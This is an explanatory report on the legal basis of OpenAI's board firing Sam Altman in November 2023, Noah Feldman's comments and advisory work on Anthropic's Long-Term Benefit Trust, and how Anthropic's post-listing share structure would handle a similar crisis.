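# Noah Feldman on the November 2023 OpenAI Board Crisis

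## What happened at OpenAI in November 2023, and did its board have the legal power to do it?

On 17 November 2023, the board of the charity that controlled OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. It reinstated him five days later. The views of Noah Feldman, a Harvard law professor who had advised OpenAI's rival Anthropic on its governance, are relevant because constitutional lawyers study how well a written division of power holds up when the people under it refuse to follow it.

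### The structure in 2023

Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation with a charity's tax exemption. It raised $130.5 million from donors, according to Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal scholars, economists, former OpenAI employees and others to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Building advanced AI models costs far more than that, so in 2019 the charity created a subsidiary that outsiders could invest in. OpenAI called it a capped-profit company. Investors could earn up to a set multiple of their money, at most 100 times, and everything above the cap would go to the charity.

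Lawyers call this arrangement nonprofit control, meaning that a charity's board has the final say over a profit-making company. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, 2024) describes the structure. The charity, OpenAI, Inc., owned and controlled a management company, OpenAI GP LLC. The management company ran both OpenAI LP, the partnership where employees and outside investors held their stakes, and OpenAI LLC, in which the partnership held a majority stake and Microsoft a minority stake. The charity's board therefore governed every layer.

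Microsoft was by far the largest investor. It invested $1 billion in 2019 and agreed to invest another $10 billion within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, much of it in cloud computing rather than cash. Accounts of what it received in return differ. A Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2023) put Microsoft's stake in the operating company at 49 percent, with another 49 percent held by other investors and employees and 2 percent by the charity. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, write that instead of ordinary shares, Microsoft received a right to as much as half of OpenAI's financial returns until it had recovered part of its investment. In either case, Microsoft had no seat on the board.

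### Five days in November

The board had six members that month. Altman sat on it with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chairman, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The other three were independent directors without equity in OpenAI: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

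On Friday 17 November the board met without Brockman and removed Altman as chief executive and as a director. It also removed Brockman as chairman, and he quit the company the same day. OpenAI (2023) publicly attributed the decision to a review that found Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

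Four directors appear to have fired Altman, although TIME magazine put the number at three in a May 2024 article. OpenAI's announcement lists four remaining directors, and Godoy (2023), in *Few ways to force OpenAI governance changes*, reported for Reuters that Sutskever worked with the other three to remove Altman and Brockman. TIME may have counted only the independent directors, or left out Sutskever because he soon changed sides. The difference matters legally because OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors, which on a board of six means at least four, remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting.

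Microsoft learned of the firing about a minute before the public did. Over the weekend investors and employees pressed for Altman's return, but talks with the board failed, and on Sunday the directors appointed another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, formerly of the streaming service Twitch. On Monday 20 November Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research lab at Microsoft. The same day OpenAI's staff sent the board a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had assured them of jobs, unless the directors reinstated the two men and resigned. Fan and Nguyen count nearly 670 signatures from a staff of 700; the number soon rose above 700, out of about 770. The signatories wrote that the board's handling of the dismissal had "undermined our mission and company". Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he regretted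 his part in the board's actions.

Late on 21 November OpenAI announced an agreement in principle. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back, though not their board seats. Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, became chairman of a new board. Its other members were Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, and D'Angelo, the only director to stay on. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board, OpenAI told its staff.

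Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, later described these days in Fortune as a clash between the board's charter and the company's capital, and concluded, "The capital won." That is a fair account of who prevailed, but the evidence mostly suggests that the directors had the law on their side.

### Who could overrule the directors

Shareholders elect the directors of an ordinary company and can replace them, but a charity has no shareholders. Godoy reported that under OpenAI's bylaws only the sitting directors could elect or remove a director. Alexander Reid, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, told her that such self-perpetuating boards are very common among them.

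OpenAI's investors held stakes lower in the corporate structure, which gave them no vote on the nonprofit's board. This too is normal for a business that a charity owns. Investors may share in the profits, but they typically cannot sit on the charity's board or elect its members because, as The Fletcher School at Tufts University explains, that would look like a conflict of interest. OpenAI was unusual because it combined a charity's board with a technology company's need for capital. Venture capital firms normally take board seats in the startups they back, which gives them a say in hiring and firing management. A specialist at New York University's business school, whom Fortune (2023) interviewed that week, found it unusual that people who supplied so much capital had no say in how it was used. Minor Myers, a law professor at the University of Connecticut, described the legal consequence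 to Reuters: "There is nobody exactly who is in the seat of an injured investor."

The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired in December 2023, conducted the fullest inquiry into Altman's firing. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they found that the old board "acted within its broad discretion" when it dismissed Altman, and also that his conduct "did not mandate removal". These findings are consistent, because a board with discretion may dismiss a chief executive it is not obliged to dismiss.

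WilmerHale's lawyers were more critical of how the board fired Altman. They found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without notifying key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The directors had expected the firing to ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. WilmerHale attributed the decision to a loss of trust and ruled out concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances as causes.

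That last finding calls for some caution. The committee that commissioned the review consisted of Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board in the settlement that restored Altman, and OpenAI released only a summary of the review. In a joint statement printed in Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024), Toner and McCauley responded that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". The review is more persuasive on the board's legal power, since a committee that wanted Altman to stay had little reason to find that his opponents had acted within their rights.

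### What the directors owed, and to whom

Directors also have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for a purpose or for other people, not for themselves. In a typical company, they owe this duty to the shareholders. The directors of a charity owe it to the charity's purposes, as *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains. In Delaware's leading case, *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the state's supreme court held that those who control a charitable foundation have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". OpenAI's stated purpose, in the amended articles of incorporation it filed in 2020, was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

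The investors had agreed to this order of priorities. The capped-profit company's operating agreement, quoted in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025), provided that its duty to the mission and to the principles of OpenAI's Charter would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". When OpenAI announced the structure in 2019, it said that all investors and employees agree to put the Charter first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Another clause advised investors to regard their money "in the spirit of a donation". Altman had told a Senate committee in May 2023, six months before the firing, that the charity's principal beneficiary was "humanity, not OpenAI investors".

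By Monday 20 November some investors feared losing hundreds of millions of dollars, and they asked lawyers whether they could sue. The investors had accepted the risk of such a loss in writing, and the directors had no obligation to put avoiding it ahead of the mission, so under these documents the loss was not in itself a breach of duty. Paul Weitzel, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, told Reuters that even if investors found a way to sue, they would have a "weak case". OpenAI's use of a limited liability company as its operating arm may have shielded the directors further, he said, and the law gives companies wide latitude for decisions that turn out badly. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess a business decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest.

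Critics could challenge the board on both conditions. WilmerHale found that the board had not made a full inquiry, which bears on whether it acted with care. On conflicts of interest, Fan and Nguyen point out that D'Angelo was developing Poe, an AI chatbot platform that they regard as a competitor of OpenAI (D'Angelo disputes this). They also question the independence of Toner and McCauley because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and takes the long-term risks of AI very seriously. The charge against Toner and McCauley is legally weaker than the one against D'Angelo, because a conviction about AI risk is not a financial interest, and a charity with OpenAI's purpose could hardly object to directors who held that conviction.

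Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz argue that the directors were doing their job if they acted because they could no longer supervise Altman, and so could no longer tell whether he was advancing the charity's purposes. The board's statement and WilmerHale's account of a breakdown in trust both fit that explanation. In the statement, the directors complained that Altman's lack of candour hindered the board in its responsibilities. A board may insist on accurate information from its chief executive even if there has been no safety scandal.

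### Would wrecking the company have harmed the mission?

A serious objection is that, even if the directors owed nothing to the investors, they still owed the mission an organisation capable of pursuing it, and by Monday evening they were close to having no staff. *Oberly v. Kirby* supports this objection, because the duty in that case covers a charity's assets as well as its goals, and the OpenAI charity's main asset was its control of the company. So does the Charter, in which OpenAI committed itself to staying at the cutting edge of AI because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". The employees were also on their way to Microsoft, where no charity would have had the final say over their work. Someone who cared only about the mission could reasonably have thought that the worst result available.

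However, under the Charter the mission does not depend on OpenAI's own success. OpenAI would consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to reach the goal, and it promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. Brockman had said much the same in 2019, when he described the aim as making AGI go well for the world, whoever built it. During the crisis the board approached Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a merger, which would have been consistent with this part of the Charter, but he declined.

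The documents therefore allowed the directors to sacrifice the company for the mission, but only if doing so served the mission better. That was hard to argue by 20 November, when Anthropic was unwilling to merge with OpenAI and Microsoft was ready to hire its staff. The vote of 17 November may still have been lawful. According to WilmerHale, the directors did not foresee the collapse, and a court applying the business judgment rule would have examined how they reached their decision rather than how it turned out. They can fairly be criticized for failing to foresee the collapse, which was a failure of preparation. The argument that the mission came before the company works better as a justification for taking Altman back. Once nearly all the staff were ready to leave, directors loyal to the mission could conclude that giving way would serve it better than holding out.

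### Who can enforce a duty to a mission

Typically, only a charity's directors and the state attorney general have standing to sue over a breach of duty there. Godoy noted that in November 2023 this left Sutskever as perhaps the only person outside government who could formally have challenged the decision. Axios' *OpenAI governance opens it to state AG pressure* (2025) explains that the relevant attorneys general for OpenAI are those of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based.

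State attorneys general have powers ranging from changing an organisation's leadership to closing it down, though they usually go that far only after finding fraud or illegal conflicts of interest. They can often get changes without suing. In 2016, for example, the trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey agreed to replace some of its board members after Pennsylvania's attorney general challenged its spending. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz warn that depleted budgets make it hard for regulators to intervene effectively, and Frazier doubts that state officials have the resources or the political will. Even so, the two attorneys general imposed conditions when OpenAI restructured in 2025.

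Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's mission as a donor. He had given it $38 million in its early years, and in 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and the company for turning a charity into a for-profit business. California's attorney general declined to join the suit. Two claims went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026: breach of charitable trust, which is the misuse of money given for a particular charitable purpose, and unjust enrichment. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's gifts were not specific enough to create such a trust, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. They also argued that he had missed the time limits, which were three years for the first claim and two for the second, The Free Press Journal reported.

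On 18 May 2026, after about two hours, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day and dismissed the claims. The jurors answered no question about the allegations themselves, which The Decoder (2026) confirmed from the verdict form. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, stressed to the Daily Journal that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust". The verdict therefore leaves open what OpenAI's leaders owed to the mission, and the suit concerned the company's turn to profit, not the firing of Altman. Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Fortune (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers suggested the appeal would be difficult, because whether Musk sued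 in time is a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer.

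## What has Noah Feldman said about the crisis, and from what position?

Feldman has said very little in public about Altman's firing. His one documented remark in coverage of the crisis is a few sentences from May 2024 about Anthropic's structure, not OpenAI's board. He writes regularly for Bloomberg Opinion but does not appear to have published a column there on the firing. He therefore has no documented view on whether the directors had the authority to act, what they owed the investors or how much power Microsoft had over them.

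Another Bloomberg columnist, Matt Levine, did write about the crisis as it unfolded. Fortune quoted his argument that the board could keep controlling OpenAI's legal entities forever, but that there would be no point "if everyone quits to join Sam Altman at Microsoft". There is no evidence of whether Feldman shares Levine's view of Microsoft's leverage.

### The remark in TIME

Billy Perrigo asked in TIME whether Anthropic was vulnerable to the same kind of crisis. Like OpenAI, Anthropic has an unusual structure. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns with a stated public purpose and the interests of those it affects. It also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a growing share of its directors. During the crisis, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general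 counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he said no. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Perrigo that the company's checks and balances made it "much harder for something like that to happen".

Perrigo then quoted Feldman, whom he described as a former adviser, as saying, "Nothing exactly like this has been tried, to my knowledge." Feldman added that even the best designs in the world "sometimes don't work", but that a tremendous amount of thought had gone into this one and he had "great hopes that it will succeed".

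Feldman was more guarded than Israel. He did not say that a repeat of the OpenAI crisis was impossible, or even unlikely, and he did not say what would count as success. The investors who questioned Israel wanted to know that Anthropic's board would not suddenly throw the company into chaos. Anthropic's founders had set up the trust to have directors who would give proper weight to safety when it conflicted with profit. A structure could completely reassure the investors and still fail to do what the founders wanted, and Feldman's hopes could refer to either goal.

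The remark implies little about OpenAI. If nothing exactly like Anthropic's model had been tried, then Feldman must regard OpenAI's nonprofit control as a different model, but he did not call it worse or blame its design for what happened. His line about good designs that fail was most likely a warning about Anthropic's design, since Perrigo quoted it to show that people close to Anthropic regarded its structure as experimental. Because the article opens with the firing, a reader might instead take the line as sympathetic to OpenAI's design.

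Feldman's May 2024 warning was not necessarily a lesson from the OpenAI crisis, because his collaborators had expressed similar caution before it. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who drafted the trust, wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that Anthropic saw it as "a kind of modest experiment". They published the piece on a Harvard Law School forum on corporate governance three weeks before the firing.

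Feldman also expressed his "great hopes" before Anthropic went public, so he was not judging its present structure. When he spoke, Anthropic was a private company and its trustees chose one of five directors. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), it became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026, and its founders keep 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters.

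### Discussions without a public record

Feldman has probably said more about the crisis to professional audiences. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, where two of the trust's drafters are partners, advertised a webinar with him whose topics included recent news in AI corporate governance, why AI companies adopt extra governance measures, and the pros and cons of the structures they use. The notice refers readers to the drafters' article, so it dates from late October 2023 or later. A discussion of those topics in the following months could hardly have avoided OpenAI, but the notice lists only the planned topics and does not record what Feldman said.

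On 20 March 2024 he also took part in a conference on AI and corporate governance held by New York University's law school and Wilson Sonsini. Wilson Sonsini's agenda (2024) lists him on the panel "Scholarly Perspectives on Alternative Governance Structures and AI", with Roberto Tallarita of Harvard and Steven Davidoff Solomon of Berkeley. Israel spoke on an earlier panel that morning. NYU Law's *The Long and Winding Road* (2024) describes the event as virtual and by invitation only.

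Tallarita had written soon after the firing that "creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive" (quoted in Fried and Reiter (2026), *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*). Feldman's answer to him would be useful to know, since Anthropic's trust is one such structure. Fried and Reiter thank Feldman for comments on their paper, which is highly critical of how OpenAI's directors used their power. Academics routinely thank colleagues who disagree with them, so the acknowledgement does not show that he shares their conclusions.

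### His work for Anthropic

Feldman is best known as a constitutional scholar. His Harvard Law School faculty profile, *Noah Feldman*, describes his field as constitutional studies, with an emphasis on subjects including power and ethics and the "design of innovative governance solutions". Two decades before the crisis, he helped Iraq draft its constitution. In 2021 he founded Ethical Compass Advisors, a consultancy that designs governance arrangements for technology companies. His profile at the speakers' agency APB Speakers, also titled *Noah Feldman*, lists Meta, eBay, TikTok and "major AI startups" among the consultancy's clients.

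One of those startups was evidently Anthropic, which was also founded in 2021. TIME described Feldman as an outside consultant to the company while it was setting up "the earliest stages of its governance structure". John Morley, a law professor at Yale, and David Berger and Amy Simmerman of Wilson Sonsini drafted the trust. In an endnote, they wrote that they and the company had "worked closely with" Feldman and Seth Berman, whose affiliations they listed as Harvard Law School and Ethical Compass Advisors.

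The timing and content of his work are less clear. TIME reported that Anthropic's founders decided in 2023 to set up the trust, while Anthropic wrote that it had been developing the structure "since the birth of Anthropic". If Feldman advised only at the earliest stages, much of the detailed drafting may have come later. Neither TIME nor the drafters attribute any particular provision to him. He deserves some credit or blame for the general approach, but calling the trust his design would overstate his role.

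### An earlier outside body

Feldman had tried to bind a technology company through an outside body once before. According to APB Speakers, he "conceived and architected" Facebook's Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts who review the company's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. The company has promised to carry out the panel's rulings on individual posts, but it can reject the panel's wider policy recommendations, and the panel has no say in who runs the company. Anthropic's trustees do not rule on the company's decisions, but they can choose some of the people who make them. OpenAI's nonprofit board had more power than either body, since it could overrule management and dismiss it. The Oversight Board has since criticized Anthropic in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, which examines the document in which Anthropic sets out how its AI model, Claude,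 should behave. The panel found Anthropic's aspirations sincere, but warned that "aspirations without recourse and oversight risk leaving users empty handed". That criticism concerns the rules for Claude and not the trust, but it rests on the same idea as both of the bodies Feldman worked on, that a company's good intentions need someone outside management to enforce them.

### Why he favoured self-regulation

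Feldman's comments from the months before the crisis explain why he thought such structures were worth building. In *Regulating AI Will Be Essential. And Complicated* (April 2023), he predicted that calls to pause AI development would fail. He argued that AI would need rules, as every comparably powerful technology had, and that the first thing to settle was who should make them.

Feldman gave a fuller answer around the beginning of May on Stay Tuned with Preet, a CAFE podcast hosted by the former federal prosecutor Preet Bharara. He started from a 2022 survey in which nearly half of the AI researchers who responded saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. He found it very unusual for the people building a technology to say this about it. The Manhattan Project scientists who built the first atomic bombs had feared their invention too, but they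 worked under government control in a war they saw as a fight for survival. Private companies were building AI, "for-profit in some cases, non-profit in other cases".

Feldman argued that if the people who knew most were worried, work on regulation had to start at once. He thought governments would almost certainly have to regulate in the long run, but they were slow, and in Washington neither party wanted the other to get the credit for a new law. Companies would have to fill the gap with "genuine and meaningful safety-oriented self-regulation". He declined to give his own figure for the risk, saying he was not expert enough in the technology.

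This argument supports structures like both Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Feldman mentioned for-profit and nonprofit developers together and expressed no preference for either. He presented self-regulation as a stopgap until governments acted, a more modest role than either company's founders sometimes claimed for their structures. But self-regulation can fill that gap only if companies follow their own rules even when doing so hurts them, a difficulty the OpenAI crisis exposed six months later. Feldman did not discuss on the podcast what would make a company keep to its rules in that situation.

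Feldman came closest to that problem when Bharara asked him whether constitutions matter. He replied that they matter a lot, "but they're not the only thing". A constitution records what a group agreed at a given moment about how to govern itself, and it shapes the group's later arguments. He gave the example of Iraq, where people still elect their government as the 2005 constitution prescribes. But the country went through years of civil war after adopting it, and an ordinary Iraqi may be unable to get a court to uphold the rights it guarantees.

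Feldman was talking about countries and has not publicly applied the point to OpenAI. It fits the events of November 2023, when the directors had a sound legal claim to control but the staff and investors would not accept how they used it. Feldman has also been reluctant to dismiss political experiments just because they ended badly. *Constitutional scholar Noah Feldman profiled by Lincoln Caplan* (Caplan, 2020) describes his argument that the Arab uprisings should not be judged a failure, although outside Tunisia they led to civil war, terrorism or renewed dictatorship. Someone who thinks this way could believe that OpenAI's nonprofit control was worth trying even though it broke down, but it is unknown whether Feldman does.

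### Expertise, interest and disclosure

Feldman's work for Anthropic makes him better informed than most commentators. Few people have helped design a body meant to restrain an AI company, and those who have may know things that outside critics cannot check. In May 2026, Fried and Reiter noted that the full details of one central provision, which allows stockholders to override the trust, were still not public.

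The same work gives him an interest in the outcome. His reputation as a designer of institutions depends partly on whether those institutions work, and his consultancy sells advice on building them. Companies would have more reason to pay for that advice if they concluded that OpenAI had merely chosen a bad structure than if they concluded that no written structure can withstand investors and employees. None of this shows that Feldman slanted his opinion, and TIME's description of him suggests that his work for Anthropic was over by May 2024. Still, his admission that the model was untried and might fail is more credible because it ran against his interest. His "great hopes" are weak evidence that the model will succeed, since anyone who had worked on it would be expected to have them.

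TIME's readers could make that allowance because Perrigo told them about the consultancy, but readers of Feldman's columns may not always have been able to. Six weeks after the firing, Feldman (2023) discussed The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft in *The New York Times has an edge in suit against OpenAI*. The Daily Item, a local paper in Massachusetts, reprinted the column with a note identifying him as a Bloomberg columnist, a Harvard law professor and an author. Neither the note nor the column mentions that he had advised one of OpenAI's main competitors.

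The column does not discuss OpenAI's board either, although nonprofit status was relevant to its subject. Feldman explained that courts are more likely to excuse copying for educational and nonprofit purposes, and he predicted that the Times would describe ChatGPT as part of a business that charges fees. He did not mention that a nonprofit controlled that business.

The omission of Anthropic looks less serious given what he argued. He concluded that OpenAI and Microsoft ought to pay for the news their products rely on, because chatbots cannot gather facts themselves and would ruin the newspapers that do. His argument covered "ChatGPT and other LLMs" (large language models), which Anthropic also sells. A rule based on it would have cost Anthropic money too, so the column did not obviously favour his former client. Even so, readers would normally want to know that a columnist criticising a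 company has worked for its rival. Bloomberg's original may have carried a disclosure that the reprint left out, and one column is not enough to establish whether he usually discloses this work.

Wilson Sonsini's notice for the webinar similarly omits Feldman's connection to Anthropic, which was directly relevant there. It says that Berger, Simmerman and Morley all advised Anthropic on the trust, while Feldman's biography names Facebook and eBay as his clients. His role was public, since the drafters had credited him in their article and the notice linked to it. But someone deciding how far to trust his view of AI companies' governance would have had to follow the link and read the first endnote to learn that he had helped Anthropic design its own.

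## Why did legal control fail, and would the structure Feldman advised on do better?

OpenAI's bylaws gave the directors the final say over who ran the company. But the company needed its employees' work and Microsoft's money and computers, so the employees and Microsoft could put great pressure on the board without breaking any rule.

### How people without a vote prevailed

OpenAI depended on Microsoft's computers to train new models and run ChatGPT. Much of Microsoft's promised investment was still to come, as computing power, which gave Microsoft leverage over the directors. Gad Weiss, a legal scholar, discusses this kind of pressure in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, a 2025 working paper. As Fried and Reiter summarise it, investors who pay in stages can use that leverage to make a startup give safety less weight, and large technology companies can use their influence over a startup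 for their own ends.

Microsoft's offer to hire the staff weakened the board's position even more. People who threaten to resign in protest usually risk ending up without a job or finding that their colleagues have stayed behind. Microsoft's assurance of jobs largely removed both risks. OpenAI could not have stopped the staff from moving to Microsoft, because California does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. If the directors had held out, they would have kept full legal control of the company but would have had almost nobody left to run its models.

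The employees also had money at stake. OpenAI was preparing to let them sell some of their shares to outside investors at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Nobody would pay that price for a company without its chief executive and most of its staff. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls employees with equity "superstakeholders" and predicts that they will care more about profit than about a social mission. The staff letter doesn't show how much this mattered, because people who believed in Altman or in the mission signed it too. Leaving for Microsoft would also have put the value of their shares at risk, so money explains why employees wanted Altman back better than it explains why they were willing to leave.

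The board's silence made this pressure harder to resist. The directors did not have to give the staff their reasons, and saying less may have seemed legally safer. But they could not order employees to stay, so they had to persuade them. Employees had to weigh an unexplained charge against what they knew of Altman. WilmerHale's account of a breakdown in trust came out more than three months after the staff had made their choice.

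### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, on which Feldman advised, exercises its power as a stockholder. Directors ordinarily have strong reasons to put financial returns first, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic argued in its 2023 explanation of the trust that becoming a public benefit corporation would not change those incentives, because that legal form does not make directors answerable to the public. The company therefore created "a different kind of stockholder", with votes but no financial interest.

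The trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, whose only purpose is to elect and remove directors. Under the original plan it would choose one of five directors, then two, then three, as the company reached certain dates and funding milestones. Anthropic must also notify the trust in advance of some major actions. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), these include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. The notice requirement gives the trust no veto, so trustees who object have to act through the directors they choose. Those directors do not take orders from the trust and have the same duties as the rest of the board, including duties to stockholders.

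Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search, and the trustees have since elected their own successors for one-year terms. They can normally change the trust's rules only with the agreement of the board or the other stockholders. But a supermajority of stockholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic calls this a "failsafe". It reasoned that people rarely get a new institution right the first time, and that the required supermajority should rise as the trust gains power and the company gains experience with it.

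### What the stock-market listing changed

Going public in November 2026 gave Anthropic's founders much more power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, sets out five classes of stock. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes most of them, and *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) adds the role of the employees' class.

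| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9 percent in total | Yes |
| N | Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1 percent on general matters | No |
| T | The trust | Elects the trust's directors | No |
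| E | Employees | On specified protections | No |

The founders' single Class F share lets them outvote everyone else on general matters even after giving away most of their wealth. They also use it to elect every director the trust does not choose. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to use the share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it.

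Accounts of the trust's power after the listing differ. Stokel-Walker writes that the trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reports for the Associated Press that it elects only three on its own. It nominates a fourth, but a board committee, which Anthropic expects the founders to control, must consent to that person's appointment or removal. Ortutay's version is more exact, and it means the trust can't choose a majority of the board on its own.

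The consent rule appears to be new. When loops, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, went through the company's charter in early October 2026, the trust had four seats, with no mention of a committee's consent. If the rule is new, the trust lost its independent majority through the listing. It had not been using that majority fully, because one of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026 and the trustees had not replaced him five months later. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by other stockholders, with the chief executive entitled to break most ties.

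### If the trust's directors fired the chief executive

Suppose directors chosen by the trust wanted to dismiss Dario Amodei against the wishes of Anthropic's investors and staff. The following analysis is an inference from the rules, not Feldman's view.

With all seven directors present, a dismissal would ordinarily take four votes. The trust's three directors would need one more, either from the director whose appointment needed the committee's consent or from one of the three whom the founders elected. The founders would be unlikely to approve a candidate whom they expected to turn on Amodei, but people change their minds once they see how a company works from the inside. If one agreed, Amodei would lose his job as chief executive. He would probably remain a director if he held one of the seats that the founders' votes fill, as he held one of the common stockholders' seats before the listing.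 OpenAI's board, by contrast, could remove Altman as chief executive and director at once.

Stockholders could sue the four directors, whereas OpenAI's investors had little prospect of suing successfully. But Delaware law protects directors of a public benefit corporation when they balance profit against its other aims, are well informed, and have no personal interest in the decision. A court would also be unlikely to give Amodei his job back.

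Several other people could reverse the decision:

- Any one of the four directors could change sides, as Sutskever did at OpenAI.
- The trustees could replace the three directors whom they elect alone, so investors and staff would press the trustees as well as the board.
- The founders could not remove those three directors in an ordinary stockholder vote. But according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

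Public investors are not on the list. Anthropic warned them in the prospectus that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote. Amazon and Google, whose positions are closest to Microsoft's at OpenAI, normally have no votes.

If the founders and employees agreed, they could restore Amodei under the company's own rules without having to threaten to leave. Such a crisis might end sooner than OpenAI's and do less damage, but the trust would still have lost to much the same kinds of people who defeated OpenAI's board.

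A walkout would be a real danger if the founders were divided or the employees' votes fell short. Anthropic's staff could leave for a competitor as easily as OpenAI's could, and the company would still have enormous bills to pay. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the prospectus lists $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz gives revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate the leases equal more than six years of revenue. Directors who faced those payments with no staff would have a strong reason to give in, and a legal one, since they also have duties to stockholders.

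Anthropic would be stronger than OpenAI was in some ways. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion, so no single backer could quickly leave it short of money. Its employees can eventually sell their shares on the stock market rather than depend on a private sale that a boardroom fight could ruin. Leaving would also hurt the founders in a way it did not hurt Altman. If leaving Anthropic also meant leaving the company that holds their special share, the departure of five of them would end their voting majority after 90 days. The trust would then have the most power over the company, though the business might be much weaker by then.

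### Would the trust do too little or too much?

Critics disagree about how the trust is likely to fail. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Stein-Perlman (2024) doubted that it could do anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic had not said how large a supermajority of stockholders was needed to override the trust. Morley and colleagues, who drafted the trust, had also written that the company and some groups of long-standing stockholders could enforce the trust agreement. Stein-Perlman admitted not knowing what that meant in practice. It might only allow someone to sue trustees who neglect their purpose, which every trust needs, or it might also give investors a way to harass trustees who take that purpose seriously.

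A later post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, weakened part of this criticism. According to the post, the charter keeps the Class T stock in place indefinitely unless the trust decides otherwise. loops read the 2026 charter the same way and concluded that the power to override the trust had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished then, might limit whom the trust can appoint.

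The trust has put several people on Anthropic's board, so "powerless" is too strong a word, but Stein-Perlman was right that these appointments are little evidence of how much power it would have in a dispute. The appointments that loops attributes to the trust in October were Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, experienced executives whom investors would have no reason to oppose. Of the original five trustees, only Neil Buddy Shah remains. He serves with the security analyst Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, and one seat is empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

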